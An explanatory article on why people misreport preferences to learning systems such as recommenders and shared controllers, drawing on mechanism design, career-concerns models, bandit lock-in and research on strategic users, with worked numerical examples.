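# Misreporting preferences to an AI system that learns from each report

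## What happens when preference reports retrain the system that asks for them?

Misreporting preferences to a learning system means telling it something other than what one currently wants, in order to change what it does later. The report may be a star rating, a ranking, a chat message or a click. Recommender systems, which choose songs, videos or products for their users, learn from such reports, as do language models whose developers train them on people's judgements of rival answers. Economists have studied a closely related problem for decades, mostly in votes and auctions. Their field, mechanism design, looks for rules that still work when the people answering pursue their own interests. Unlike a ballot, which settles one question, an answer to a learning system also changes how the system chooses next time, and sometimes what it asks.

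*Measuring Strategization in Recommendation* (Cen, Ilyas and colleagues, 2024) gives two everyday examples. A Spotify listener ignores a "guilty pleasure" song that she likes because she worries that the service will recommend too many songs like it. A TikTok user taps the heart on a video he did not enjoy because he likes its creator and expects the tap to get him more of that creator's videos. Both misreport what they liked in order to influence what they are shown next.

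### The loop and its notation

Four quantities describe the situation. The subscript *t* numbers the rounds.

| Symbol | Meaning | In a music player | In a shared office |
|---|---|---|---|
| θₜ | the person's preference | how much she enjoys jazz | the temperature he would like |
| rₜ | the report | a thumbs-up, a skip | a number he enters on a panel |
| sₜ | the learner's state, meaning everything it has retained from earlier reports | its estimate of her taste | its estimate of what the office wants |
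| aₜ | the learner's action | the next song | the heater setting, or the next question on the panel |

In each round, the learner uses its state sₜ to choose an action aₜ = A(sₜ), where A is its rule for choosing. The person, whose preference is θₜ, responds with a report rₜ. The learner then updates its state to sₜ₊₁ = F(sₜ, rₜ), where F is its rule for updating, and chooses its next action aₜ₊₁ = A(sₜ₊₁). Because F takes the report as input but not the preference, whoever chooses the report can influence the next action.

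Cen, Ilyas and Mądry (2023) specify F in *User Strategization and Trustworthy Algorithms*. Their platform assigns a weight to each of several candidate models of the user. After each response, it updates the weights by Bayes' rule, multiplying each model's weight by the probability that the model gave to that response and then rescaling the weights to add up to one. For example, a music player might start with equal weights on two models, a jazz lover who finishes 80% of jazz tracks and an indifferent listener who finishes 20%. If the user finishes the first jazz track, the weight on "jazz lover" rises from 0.5 to 0.8; if the user skips it instead, the weight falls to 0.2.

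Now suppose a listener who loves jazz skips the track because she does not want a week of nothing else. The weight still falls to 0.2. The calculation is correct, but it assumes that a response depends on the person and the item, and not on the algorithm that will use it. Developers commonly make this assumption, which Cen and colleagues single out. When people choose rₜ with F in mind, a skip can mean either that they dislike jazz or that they like it but want to limit how much of it the system recommends.

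### Whose reports, and what kind

A *personal learner* serves one person and learns only from that person's reports, like a music player that uses only its owner's listening history. A *shared learner* pools reports from many people and acts for all of them, like a heater in a shared office. Many commercial systems mix the two. Boutilier, Mladenov and Tennenholtz (2023) explain in *Modeling Recommender Ecosystems* that recommenders generally estimate a user's tastes from both that user's past behaviour and other users'. A skip in one household can therefore change the songs that play in another. They add that a system may show someone an unpromising item mainly because the response will improve its estimates of other people's tastes. Language models are large-scale shared learners. An and Du (2026), in *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice*, describe training on human feedback as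 compressing many people's differing judgements into a single model.

Some reports are explicit, such as a star rating given in answer to "how much did you like this?", and others are behaviour that the system treats as a report, such as how many seconds someone listens before moving on. Someone who skips a good song to influence later recommendations misses the song, whereas someone who presses thumbs-down while it plays to the end loses almost nothing. Cen and colleagues include this difference in their model, where a user may get the same enjoyment from fifty seconds of a song whichever button she presses, although the buttons can have quite different effects on what she hears afterwards.

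### One round only

Ana, Ben and Chloe share an office heater with a dial from 0 to 10. Their ideal settings are 2, 6 and 7, and each person is worse off the further the heater is set from their ideal. In the first case, a controller collects one number from each of them, sets the heater once, and retains nothing.

If the controller takes the mean, honest numbers give 5. Chloe can raise the mean to 6 by claiming 10, which suits her better. Ben can get exactly the 6 he wants by claiming 9 while the other two stay honest. If all three misreport, they can end up claiming 0, 8 and 10, where none of them gains by changing their own number alone. The mean is then 6, which is a reasonable temperature for this office, but only Ben likes it best and all three numbers the controller received are false.

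If the controller takes the median (the middle number), honest reports give 6 and exaggerating doesn't help. If Chloe claims 10, the median is still 6. She could change the result only by reporting a number below 6, which would move the heater further from the 7 she wants. Ana could change it only by reporting a number above 6, which would move it further from her 2. Ben already has the setting he wants. The median rule is *strategyproof*, which means that nobody can gain by misreporting, whatever the others report.

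The argument requires *single-peaked* preferences, meaning that the options lie along a line, each person has one favourite point, and each person prefers the closer of any two options on the same side of that point. Preferences over temperatures, tax rates and positions along a road often fit this pattern. Moulin (1980), in *On strategy-proofness and single peakedness*, studied voting schemes in which each person reports only a peak, and found that strategic considerations justify giving the median a central role.

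That obstacle is the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem of the 1970s, which covers rules that pick a single winner from three or more options without using chance or restricting what people may prefer. Every such rule lets one fixed voter decide, has an option that can never win, or gives some voter a reason to misreport in some situation.

Conitzer and Walsh, in *Barriers to Manipulation in Voting*, illustrate the third possibility with three voters and a familiar rule. The option with the most first-place votes wins, and ties go to the option that comes first alphabetically. One voter backs *a*, another backs *b*, and the third ranks *c* first, *b* second and *a* last. An honest vote for *c* produces a three-way tie that *a* wins, so the third voter does better by voting for *b*.

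The theorem establishes that such situations exist under any acceptable rule, but not how often they arise. It still applies when a neural network replaces a written rule. An and Du point out that a deterministic rule learned from data remains manipulable in principle if no single voter dictates the result and every option can win. Designers also cannot make people's preferences single-peaked. Conitzer and Walsh observe that a rule that rejects every ballot that isn't single-peaked merely forces some voters to misreport.

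### Why a safe round need not stay safe

In this version, the controller stores the reports it receives. On Monday, it sets the heater to the median of the three reports, as before. On Tuesday, it collects no new reports and sets the heater to the mean of Monday's reports.

If Chloe reports her true preference of 7, she gets 6 on Monday and 5 on Tuesday. If she reports 10, she gets 6 on both days, so exaggerating brings Tuesday's setting closer to what she wants without changing Monday's. Strategyproofness guaranteed only that she could not gain on Monday by exaggerating, not that she would lose by it. In fact, she can report any number from 6 to 10 without changing Monday's setting. When a rule leaves people indifferent across such a wide range of reports, even a slight later effect can determine which one they choose.

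Ben can still gain by misreporting if the controller uses the median instead of the mean and keeps only Monday's result, not the individual reports. Recommenders often explore by showing people unfamiliar items to learn how they respond. The controller explores by running the heater three steps above Monday's setting on Tuesday and Wednesday. If Ben reports his ideal setting of 6, the office gets 6, 9 and 9, which miss his ideal by 0, 3 and 3. If he reports 3, the median of 2, 3 and 7 is 3, so the office gets 3, 6 and 6, and the misses are 3, 0 and 0. Understating his preference cuts his total discomfort from 6 to 3.

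The median is still strategyproof for anyone who cares only about Monday. Ben cares about three days, and the Monday setting that suits him best over that period is 3. His answer of 3 would have been truthful if the panel had asked which setting he would choose today, given everything that follows from it. But the panel asked what temperature he likes, so the controller will record 3 as his preferred temperature.

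Auctions show the same pattern. In a second-price auction, the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. When a single item is sold once, bidding one's true value is never worse than any other bid. *Bring Your Own Objective* (2026) extends this result to a series of such auctions: bidding the current marginal value in every round is still at least as good as any alternative if the market is "price-taking", meaning that no single bidder can move prices. This condition is sufficient, but a weaker one might also work. Still, the one-round result did not carry over on its own, and the added condition concerns the kind of influence on later rounds that Ben has over the heater.

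A guarantee for repeated reporting therefore has to cover whole plans of reports. *Automated Dynamic Mechanism Design* (2021) counts a mechanism as incentive compatible only if, after every possible history, no strategy for future reports leaves the person better off than telling the truth. For a *forward-looking* person, who gives later rounds some weight, this is called *dynamic incentive compatibility*, and it takes into account all the later effects of each report. The paper separately treats the *myopic* person, who gives later rounds zero weight. A myopic Ben would report 6 on Monday and regret it on Tuesday.

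### What counts as a misreport

Let r°ₜ be the report that a person's present preference would produce if reports had no later effects. A *misreport* is a report that differs from r°ₜ and that the person chose for its later effects. These effects include everything the learner does after the report arrives, starting with its next action, so Chloe's 10 is a misreport even in the office where the controller sets the heater once and retains nothing.

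For behaviour, r°ₜ is what the person would do if the learner ignored it. Cen and colleagues formalise this by comparing a "naive" user, who responds to each recommendation in the way that brings the most immediate enjoyment, with a "strategic" user, who chooses a whole policy of responses to maximise total expected enjoyment over *T* rounds. When *T* = 1 the two behave alike, because there are no later recommendations to influence. The naive benchmark works well for listening time but less well for buttons, because if "like" and "dislike" bring the same immediate enjoyment, maximising enjoyment does not determine which is honest. For explicit questions, r°ₜ therefore has to be the plain answer to the question as asked.

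Whether a report is a misreport depends on the person's aim, even if that aim rests on a false belief about the learner. Someone who skips songs to train a player that counts only thumbs ratings has misreported, though the skips have no effect. The definition also applies whether or not the person and the learner share the same goals. Boutilier and colleagues distinguish these cases. If a listener picks a track she does not prefer, hoping the system will follow it with tracks she does, they call this planning as long as she believes the system is trying to serve her. They reserve "strategic" for people who act against a system with purposes of its own. That distinction matters for judging motives, but both cases count as misreports here because the learner receives a report that does not match her present taste. The word implies no blame, just as "manipulation" is a purely technical term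 for Conitzer and Walsh.

Several other things can make a report unreliable without making it a misreport:

- **Error.** Chloe means to enter 7 and enters 1. The report differs from r°ₜ, but she had no aim in making it differ.
- **Careless answering.** Ben enters 5 every morning to make the panel go away. He has a purpose, namely to save effort, and it has nothing to do with what the heater does later. Habits such as picking whatever stands at the top of a list belong here too.
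- **No settled opinion.** Ana has never thought about the temperature and says 4 because the panel wants a number. There is no r°ₜ for her answer to depart from. (Some evidence suggests that many survey answers are of this kind.)
- **Divided preferences.** Someone wants to watch junk and also wants to be a person who does not. Cen and colleagues set this apart from strategising, since the conflict lies within the person and would be there whatever the algorithm did with the click.

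For a learner, slips that fall evenly on both sides of the truth tend to cancel out as reports accumulate. Ben's routine 5s do not cancel out, and they push the learner towards 5 whatever he wants. A misreport pushes the learner towards something the person wants, and it can change direction as soon as F changes. A log of skipped songs does not record these differences, and Cen and colleagues note that platforms cannot easily separate a user's response to the content from her response to the algorithm behind it.

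## When does misreporting early pay, and why do early reports count most?

A misreport usually leaves a person worse off in the round when she makes it and better off later. Economists compare these effects using a *discount factor* d, a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies a payoff once for each round of delay. At d = 0.9, a benefit two rounds away counts 0.81 times as much as the same benefit now. A myopic person has d = 0, and someone who cares about every round equally has d = 1.

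Let c(r) be the loss from report r in the present round, and ℓₖ(r) the loss that the same report causes k rounds later. The person wants to make her total loss as small as possible:

L(r) = c(r) + d·ℓ₁(r) + d²·ℓ₂(r) + …

Suppose honesty is best for the present round taken alone, so that c reaches its minimum at the honest report r°. A smooth curve is flat at its minimum, so a small distortion of size x adds a present loss roughly proportional to x². The later losses usually still slope at r°, so they change roughly in proportion to x, which is much larger than x² when x is small. Some small distortion therefore lowers the total loss whenever the discounted slopes of the later losses at r° do not sum to zero.

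Each slope is the report's influence on a later action multiplied by what the person would gain if that action shifted. Someone with great influence over the learner has no reason to use it if the learner is already going to do what she wants.

### A report of 6.8 from someone who wants 6

Ana now has a heater to herself, and her ideal setting is 6 (in the shared office it was 2). In round one the heater uses the setting she reports. In round two a colleague who has reported 2 moves in. Ana doesn't report again, and the heater uses the average of his report and her round-one report. Her loss in each round is the squared distance between the heater's setting and 6, and she cares about both rounds equally.

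If Ana reports 6, she loses nothing in round one and 4 in round two, when the heater runs at 4. If she reports 6.1, she loses 0.01 in round one and saves almost 0.20 in round two. For any report r, her total loss is

(r − 6)² + d·((r + 2)/2 − 6)².

Setting the derivative to zero gives 4(r − 6) = d(10 − r), so her best distortion is

r − 6 = d(6 − 2)/(4 + d).

With d = 1, the distortion is 0.8 and her best report is 6.8. She loses 0.64 now but cuts her later loss from 4 to 2.56. The distortion falls to 0.44 with d = 0.5 and to zero with d = 0.

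A report of 10 would bring round two to exactly 6, but Ana reports much less than that because each further increase hurts her more in round one and helps her less in round two. She would exaggerate more if the colleague stayed longer. If the average is used for n later rounds that all count fully, she distorts her report by 4n/(4 + n), which is about 1.7 for three rounds and 3.3 for twenty.

Changing the weight the heater gives her report has a less obvious effect. If the weight in round two is 0.1 instead of 0.5, she distorts by 0.36, because she has little to gain. If it is 0.9, she distorts by only 0.20, because the heater will be set close to the temperature she wants anyway.

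To find 6.8, Ana has to know the averaging rule and roughly what her colleague will report. With squared losses, his expected report is all she needs, so if she thinks 2 and 10 equally likely, she should report 6. A wrong guess can leave her worse off than honesty. If she expects him to report 8, she lowers her own report to 5.6, and if he then reports 2, her total loss is 5, compared with 4 if she had been honest. People rarely know this much about a commercial recommender. Boutilier and colleagues accept that users may deliberately answer a system's questions inaccurately to steer what it later shows them or other people, but expect this to be limited because users can reason so little about the whole system. The formula shows how far someone who understands the rule would be tempted to misreport, which is a rough upper limit on what an ordinary listener will do.

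The argument for small distortions also depends on a smooth present loss. Suppose Ana's loss is her distance from 6, not squared. Raising her report by one step then adds one to her loss in round one and reduces it by only a half in round two, so she does best to report honestly. If the average lasts for three later rounds, the same step reduces her later losses by one and a half in total, and she should raise her report all the way to 10. She has no incentive to misreport until the later reduction exceeds the first-round loss, and then she has a large one. Cen and colleagues build a similar threshold into their model of strategic users by subtracting a penalty for the effort of departing from naive behaviour, proportional to the size of the departure, so a user doesn't steer the platform for a trivial gain.

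### Adding up a report's influence

Ana made one report. When a person reports in every round, each report enters several later actions, and one can add up its effect on all of them. Take a system that collects ten reports and, after each one, acts on the mean of all the reports so far. The first report determines the first action completely, has half the weight in the second, a third in the third, and so on down to a tenth. Its total influence is

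1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/10 = 2.93.

The fifth report has no effect on the first four actions and a weight of 1/5 in the fifth, so its total weight is 1/5 + 1/6 + … + 1/10 = 0.85. The tenth report affects only the last action, with a weight of 0.10.

With a fixed learning rate of 0.3, the system's estimate after each report is 0.7 times the old estimate plus 0.3 times the report. Raising a report by 1 raises the next action by 0.3, the one after by 0.21, and the one after that by 0.147. The effect keeps shrinking by a factor of 0.7 with each further action.

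| Report | Total influence, running mean | Total influence, fixed rate 0.3 | Weight in the last action, running mean | Weight in the last action, fixed rate 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2.93 | 0.97 | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| Fifth | 0.85 | 0.88 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| Tenth | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.30 |

Early reports have higher totals in both columns, for different reasons. Under the fixed rate, the first report's only advantage is that more rounds remain after it. If the series never ended, every report would have the same total influence of 1. Under the running mean, an early report also starts with more weight. Over the six actions that follow each report, the first has an influence of 2.45 and the fifth 0.85, whereas under the fixed rate both have 0.88.

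The last two columns matter to anyone who cares only about where the system ends up. Under the running mean, the first report affects the final estimate no more than the tenth does, and its total effect is larger only because it also influences the earlier actions. Under the fixed rate, the first report has almost no effect on the final estimate. Someone who cares only about the tenth action therefore gains most by distorting her last reports if the rate is fixed, but has no reason to prefer any round under the running mean.

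Cen and colleagues assume that a strategic user maximises the payoff she expects once the platform's beliefs have settled, with no discounting. They reason that people think about how a platform uses their data and much less about when the consequences will arrive. This assumption affects whether delay reduces misreporting. If Ana's second round came ten rounds later and she discounted by a factor of 0.9 per round, its weight would fall to about 0.35 and her distortion to 0.32, so a designer could reduce misreporting by waiting before using new reports. Waiting would have no effect on a user who considers only the long-run outcome. Which assumption fits better is an empirical question, and the answer may differ between someone choosing tonight's music and someone training a feed she expects to use for years.

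### Why a learning rate falls

A learner that updates by Bayes' rule produces the running-mean pattern without anyone deciding to favour early reports. Suppose it treats each report as the person's true preference plus random noise. Statisticians measure certainty by *precision*, which is one divided by the variance. If the learner's current belief has precision h and a single report has precision hε, the weight it gives the next report is

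learning rate = hε/(h + hε).

Every report adds hε to the precision of the belief, so the denominator of the learning rate grows. If the learner's initial precision is also hε, its successive learning rates are 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on. If it starts with no prior information, they are 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, and its estimate is the running mean of the reports.

The same thing happens to the music player whose weight on "jazz lover" fell from 0.5 to 0.2 when the listener skipped the first track. If the listener instead finishes the first five tracks, the odds in favour of "jazz lover" rise to 1,024 to 1. A skip then divides the odds by four, just as it did on the first track, but the weight falls only from 0.999 to 0.996, about a hundredth of the earlier drop.

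A falling learning rate is sensible for a learner that believes preferences stay fixed. If it believes they drift, old reports go stale, its certainty stops growing and its learning rate levels off. Holmström (1999), in *Managerial Incentive Problems*, worked out where. Let q be the variance of the drift in one round divided by the variance of the noise in one report. The weight on the old belief settles at

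μ = 1 + q/2 − √(q²/4 + q),

and the learning rate at 1 − μ. A rate of 0.3 corresponds to q of about 0.13, meaning that a preference drifts each round with about an eighth of the variance that blurs a single report. A designer who sets a fixed rate is in effect making an assumption of this sort, whether or not she thinks of it that way, and her choice also decides how much an early misreport can achieve. (Deliberate forgetting can serve as a remedy for that reason.)

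### Options that never come back

Both calculations assume that honest reports keep arriving and slowly dilute the early ones. But a recommender learns about a song only if it plays the song, and early reports affect what it plays.

Suppose a music player plays one jazz track and one folk track, scores each genre by the share of its tracks the listener has finished, and from then on plays whichever genre has the higher score. The listener finishes the jazz track and skips the folk track, so jazz scores 1 and folk scores 0. Later skips can lower the jazz score but never to 0, because the finished track still counts, and the folk score can't rise because no more folk is played. The one early skip therefore removes folk permanently, whereas a skip after nine finished folk tracks would only have lowered its score from 1 to 0.9.

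Computer scientists call this kind of problem a *bandit*, after the slot machine. A learner repeatedly picks an option and sees only that option's result. A *greedy* learner always picks whatever looks best so far. *The Greedy Advantage in Finite-Horizon Bandits* (2026) analyzes a greedy learner that starts by trying each option once, for any number of options. If exactly one option succeeds in these first trials, the learner picks it in every later round. If all of them fail, the learner picks at random until one succeeds, and each option's chance of being the first to succeed is proportional to its true success rate.

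Lock-in can happen to honest people too. If a listener would finish 80% of jazz tracks and 60% of folk tracks, there is a 12% chance (0.2 × 0.6) that she skips the first jazz track, finishes the first folk track, and never hears jazz again. Someone who misreports can cause lock-in deliberately by skipping a track she would have finished. A listener who does this because she wants slightly less folk takes a risk that Ana did not. She gets no folk at all, so she has no later folk track on which to change her answer.

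A greedy learner can sometimes escape lock-in. In *Greedy Algorithm for Structured Bandits*, Slivkins, Xu and Zuo (2025) found exactly when it does so, for a learner that chooses among finitely many possible accounts of how good its options are. The learner recovers if knowing any inferior option's true quality would be enough to show that it is inferior. Suppose the player is given the fact that the listener's finishing rates for jazz and folk add up to 140%. After playing enough folk to learn that she finishes 60% of it, the player can work out that she would finish 80% of jazz, and it switches. Without such information, there is usually a *decoy*, a false account of her tastes that is correct about folk but makes folk the best choice. The player keeps playing folk, and because she keeps finishing 60% of it, nothing she does contradicts the false account.

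Slivkins and colleagues prove that when a decoy exists, a greedy learner with one initial sample per option has some chance of choosing the inferior option forever. That chance may be very small, but this is little reassurance about someone who picks her samples, because the proof concerns honest samples that happen to mislead. They also find that greedy learning can succeed if the learner's circumstances vary enough and the payoffs follow a simple enough formula, and they cite large-scale experiments in which it did well in some settings and badly in others.

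The obvious defence is for the learner to retry rejected options now and then. Slivkins and colleagues give several reasons why developers hold back from this: exploration gives the current user a worse choice for the benefit of later ones, it complicates the system, and a platform cannot force anyone to try a product. Users may not explore enough on their own either. *Bandit Social Learning with Exploration Episodes* (Banihashem, Collina and Slivkins, 2026) studies a series of people who each make several choices in a row, with people who use an AI system and share their experiences as one motivating case. Everyone sees the full record and may experiment for their own benefit. For any fixed number of choices per person, there is a positive chance that the group abandons the better of two options after a limited number of tries. With only a few choices each, no one has enough reason to retry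 an option that looks worse on the record. The result assumes truthful records, so it shows how long a bad early record can keep its influence, but not how often people would create one by misreporting.

### The manager who cannot stop trying

The classic account of early distortion concerns managers whose employers know the distortion is happening. Holmström imagines a manager whose talent neither she nor her employers know. Her output in each period is the sum of her talent, effort and luck, and employers see the output but not its three parts. Each period, they pay her in advance a wage equal to the output they expect, with no bonus for results, so if she worked for only one period, she would make no effort.

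A manager with a career ahead of her has a reason to work hard, because employers will attribute part of this year's higher output to talent and pay her more in every later year. Economists call this motive *career concerns* and the general mechanism *signal jamming*, since the manager interferes with the signal others are trying to learn from.

Her best effort is the level at which one more unit costs her exactly as much as it adds to her discounted future wages. Heinsalu (2018), in *Corrigendum to “Managerial Incentive Problems”*, gives the corrected condition. If g′(aₜ) is the cost of one more unit of effort in period t, and hₜ is the precision of the employers' belief at the start of that period, then for a manager of fixed talent

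g′(aₜ) = d·hε/hₜ₊₁ + d²·hε/hₜ₊₂ + d³·hε/hₜ₊₃ + …

The right-hand side is a discounted version of the influence totals in the table. Holmström's printed sum started one period too early, so it included an effect on a wage that employers had already paid. Heinsalu finds that correcting this and some smaller errors does not change the results qualitatively.

For example, suppose that effort a has a disutility of a²/2, that d = 0.9, and that employers start out as certain about her talent as one year's output would make them. She then chooses an effort of 1.56 in the first year, 0.80 in the fifth and 0.53 in the tenth. The efficient level, at which one more unit of effort adds as much disutility as output, is 1. She works more than this when young and less later, because each further year's output changes employers' estimate of her talent less. Holmström thought this matched casual observation,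 and cited a study of productivity by age whose evidence he described as not overwhelmingly strong.

The decline towards zero depends on two conditions. First, talent must stay fixed. If it drifts, the employers' learning rate levels off and so does the return to effort. With a settled learning rate of 0.3 and d = 0.9, she keeps putting in 0.73 every year. Heinsalu adds the second condition, that the burden of effort must rise from the very first bit. If the first k units are no burden, effort falls to k and stays there. Reports often carry no such burden. Chloe's exaggeration on Monday in the shared office carried none, and a person in her position would keep exaggerating however little her number came to matter.

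A manager always wants to look better than she is, but in other settings people hold back because a good early result brings a penalty. Weitzman, in *The 'Ratchet Principle' and Performance Incentives*, analysed enterprises whose planners use current performance to set future targets, so the reward for doing well now competes with the burden of a harder target later. Bhaskar (2014) traces the problem to discussions of Soviet planning, in which a factory that met its target received a higher one the next year. A listener who skips a song she likes because she fears a week of nothing else is more like the factory than the manager. *The Ratchet Effect* uses a dynamic model to show that the usual statistical tests can detect the effect where none exists, so it is hard to establish how often managers hold back.

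### What is left when the learner expects it

In Holmström's model, employers work out how hard a manager in her position will try, and subtract that amount from her output before judging her talent. Their estimate is correct on average, so she gains no undeserved reputation. Holmström compares this to a rat race. She still has to make the effort, because employers will subtract it whether or not she does. If she made no effort in the first year of the numerical example, employers would still subtract 1.56 units, and their estimate of her talent would drop by half that amount.

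The same thing can happen to Ana. Suppose the heater's controller predicts how much she will overstate and subtracts that amount from her report before computing the round-two average. The prediction matches her best choice when the amount is 1. She reports 7, the controller corrects it to 6, and round two runs at 4, as it would have if she had reported honestly and the controller had made no correction. Her total loss is 5, which is the old 4 plus 1 for an uncomfortable first round. If she instead reports 6 honestly, the controller corrects it to 5 and her loss rises to 6.25. Without the correction, distorting reduced her loss by 0.8. With it, she distorts and still loses 1 more than she would have by reporting honestly to a controller that made no correction. She also distorts more than before, because she had stopped at 6.8 only once round two had improved, and the correction undoes that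 improvement.

Ana is worse off than the manager in one respect, because her extra degree in round one benefits nobody, while the manager's effort produces output and employers pay her for it. Holmström mentions a closer parallel, students who work hard for grades in a world where schooling teaches nothing useful.

Having the controller subtract exactly 1 is somewhat artificial, because the right amount depends on how far Ana's ideal lies from her colleague's report, and her ideal is what the controller is trying to infer. Given only how she reasons, the controller can still work backwards from each possible report to the ideal that would have produced it. Ana then settles on a report of about 6.83, the controller correctly infers 6, and her total loss is about 4.69. She again incurs a loss by distorting her report without changing what the controller infers.

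Both versions assume that the learner knows each person's reasons for distorting. Holmström's employers can subtract a single number because every manager in the model has the same costs, the same patience and the same wish to look talented. People who report to a music service or a shared heater differ in these respects. Cen and colleagues consider it extremely hard to remove strategic behaviour from data after the fact, since users strategise for many reasons and in many directions. Suppose half of the people reporting overstate by 2, the other half are honest, and the learner can't tell them apart, so it subtracts the average of 1 from every report. The overall mean is then right, but if two people have a true preference of 6, the learner reads the honest one as 5 and the exaggerator, who keeps half of what they added, as 7.

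## Why would anyone mislead a system that serves only them?

Ana had to share her heater and the manager had to impress her employers, so other people could keep them from getting what they wanted. A music player built to play what its only listener enjoys involves no such conflict. The listener has a reason to misreport only if the player would infer the wrong preferences from honest reports, or infer the right ones and act on them badly.

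### Horror spoofs in the comedy section

Cen and colleagues show how the wrong conclusion can arise in a simple film service. The service sorts its films into horror and comedy and has three models of a user: one who clicks only on horror, one who clicks only on comedy, and one who clicks on anything. The service earns a point for every click. The user gains a point for clicking on a film she likes and loses one for clicking on one she dislikes. Apart from an occasional random choice, the service recommends each film in proportion to its current estimate of the chance that she will click on it.

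Suppose she likes eight of the catalogue's ten horror films and two of its ten comedies, both horror spoofs. If she clicks on everything she likes, she eventually clicks on a spoof. The horror-only model gives that click a probability of zero, so Bayes' rule permanently reduces the model's weight to zero. This leaves only the "clicks on anything" model, however many other comedies she ignores. The service then recommends both categories equally, and she likes half of what it shows her.

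If she never clicks on the spoofs, the service settles on the horror-only model and shows her almost nothing but horror, of which she likes 80%. She gives up two films for a much better feed, and the service gets clicks on eight recommendations in ten instead of five. The horror-only model is still wrong about her, but so are the other two models the service could use, and this one serves her best. Cen and colleagues prove that in their example the service never earns less from a strategic user than from a naive one, as long as it keeps the same algorithm. The result also holds more generally when user and platform have identical payoffs.

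Her clicks can mislead the service when it evaluates a change to its algorithm. Suppose it considers hiding toxic films, and its filter would remove all ten horror films and the eight comedies she dislikes, leaving only the two spoofs. The service has never seen her click on a comedy, so it predicts that she will click on nothing. But she would click on both spoofs, because she would no longer have any reason to avoid them, and the service would get a click on every recommendation. Cen and colleagues prove that even if the new algorithm only shows toxic films less often, the service can expect its earnings to fall when they would rise.

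Replacing the three models with finer ones does not solve this problem. Even if the platform can closely match any pattern of clicks, a tiny change in the algorithm can make its predictions badly wrong for some users. Their clicks depend on the algorithm, so accurate data on their past behavior is a poor guide to what they will do after the change. With naive users, however, finer models can make these predictions arbitrarily accurate.

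Adding a model can even lower the platform's earnings. The horror fan relies on the platform wrongly classifying her as someone who clicks only on horror. If a new model fits her current clicks better but produces a feed she dislikes, she has to distort her clicks further or accept worse recommendations, and the platform can lose clicks as a result.

A model can also be too coarse because it leaves out something that changes. Someone may want light videos on some evenings and serious ones on others, while the platform assumes their taste is constant. Cen and colleagues mention anecdotal reports of people who keep two YouTube accounts for this reason. One remedy they propose is to offer several feeds, so that users can choose one to suit their mood instead of steering a single feed with their clicks. They call a platform *trustworthy* if users do best by behaving naively and get at least a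 minimum payoff when they do. They include the minimum because a platform that recommends only videos everyone dislikes also gives users no reason to misreport.

### Standing out from the majority

Even a system with accurate categories has to guess what a new user likes from very little data, and it usually does so by asking which existing users she resembles. Haupt, Hadfield-Menell and Podimata (2023), in *Recommending to Strategic Users*, study what this does to people's behaviour when the system wants exactly what its users want. (They also surveyed TikTok users, many of whom said they curate their feeds.) Their model has three phases:

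1. The system commits to a *policy*, a rule that turns a record of what someone has watched into a recommendation. Users know the policy.
2. During a *cold start*, the system shows each new user a mixture of content. She decides how much of each kind to watch, but chance also affects her record, because she may happen to see little of a given kind.
3. The system applies its policy to her record and from then on serves her the kind of content that the policy selects.

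Haupt and colleagues focus on a system that chooses its policy naively, as though everyone had watched only what they liked. They prove that some users will distort their viewing if they care enough about the future. The result assumes that the policy serves at least two kinds of content, that no user is indifferent between those kinds, and that every user likes some but not all of the items of each kind.

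Their main example has majority, minority and mainstream content. Suppose minority users like 80% of minority clips and no majority clips, majority users like all majority clips and no minority clips, and both groups like 80% of mainstream clips. Watching a clip is worth 1 to someone who likes it and −1 to someone who doesn't, and the future counts twice as much as the cold start. A minority user's future is therefore worth 1.6 if the system serves her minority content and nothing if it serves her majority content. Even if she watches every minority clip she sees, she has only a 28% chance of watching any during the cold start, because it yields so little data.

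If the minority is small, a naive system serves majority content to everyone who has not watched a minority clip. A minority user who watches only the minority clips she likes has a 23% chance of getting minority content later. Watching the ones she dislikes as well raises this to 28%. She loses 0.07 on average during the cold start and gains 0.08 afterwards, so she watches them all. This exaggerates the taste that sets her group apart, which the system uses to decide what to serve her. The system takes the records at face value and concludes that minority users like every minority clip.

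Haupt and colleagues assume two groups of similar size and a policy that gives majority content to anyone who has watched a mainstream clip but no minority clip. Someone who has watched nothing gets minority content. If a minority user watches the mainstream clips she likes, she gains 0.27 during the cold start but loses 0.29 on average from an 18% risk of getting majority content later. She therefore does better to watch no mainstream content, although she likes most of it. Haupt and colleagues say that she also watches minority clips she dislikes, but under this policy that would gain her nothing, since avoiding mainstream clips is enough to get her minority content.

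Both groups like mainstream clips equally, so if everyone watched honestly, those clips would not help the system tell the groups apart. Watching one suggests that a user belongs to the majority only because minority users avoid them. People who distort their viewing to help themselves therefore make things harder for others who share their tastes. Haupt and colleagues prove that, when there are two groups, a user is never worse off if the other members of her group stop distorting.

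Minority users can get poor recommendations even when everyone rates items honestly. *Can Users Fix Algorithms?* (2025) analyses a recommender that explores little and keeps only the strongest patterns in users' ratings. Even then, the system can lose the minority's tastes altogether, so that majority users get their favourite items and minority users get popular items they don't like. In this model, majority users can help by coordinating to overrate items that the minority prefers.

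Haupt and colleagues propose three changes that the system itself could make.

The first is to treat the minority as larger than it appears in the data, for instance by training on extra copies of its members' records. The system then needs less evidence before it serves someone minority content, so minority users have less need to exaggerate. But more majority users get minority content by mistake.

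The second is an "automatic incognito mode", in which the system promises users that it will ignore what they watch in some category, such as mainstream clips. Minority users can then enjoy those clips without risk, but the system has less evidence and its later recommendations may be worse. Users must also believe the promise, or they will go on avoiding the clips.

The third is to choose different content for the cold start, favouring items that people enjoy and that reveal their tastes. These aims often conflict. In the example, mainstream clips please both groups but reveal the least about which group a user belongs to.

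A system could also choose its policy to account for users' strategic responses. Haupt and colleagues prove that average welfare would then be at least as high as under a naive system. But this requires knowing how common each taste really is, and the system may have few viewing records that strategic behaviour hasn't distorted.

### Music that is hard to turn off

The film service and the recommender both misjudged what the user liked. A system can also predict her behaviour perfectly and still serve her badly, if she acts on impulses she would rather not follow. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (Shirali, 2025) models a person whose considered judgement decides whether to start on an item, while impulse decides how long she continues. The system serves only her, but its objective is to maximise the time she spends, which is not exactly what she wants.

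One of Shirali's examples is a listener who wants calm music while she works but is also a fan of a singer whose songs distract her. Suppose calm music is worth 10 to her in each round and the singer 8, but she listens to the singer for twice as long. A system that maximises listening time plays the singer. Since she can't rely on herself to stop early, she can steer the system only by refusing to start the singer's songs. This refusal misreports her preferences, though her long listening does not.

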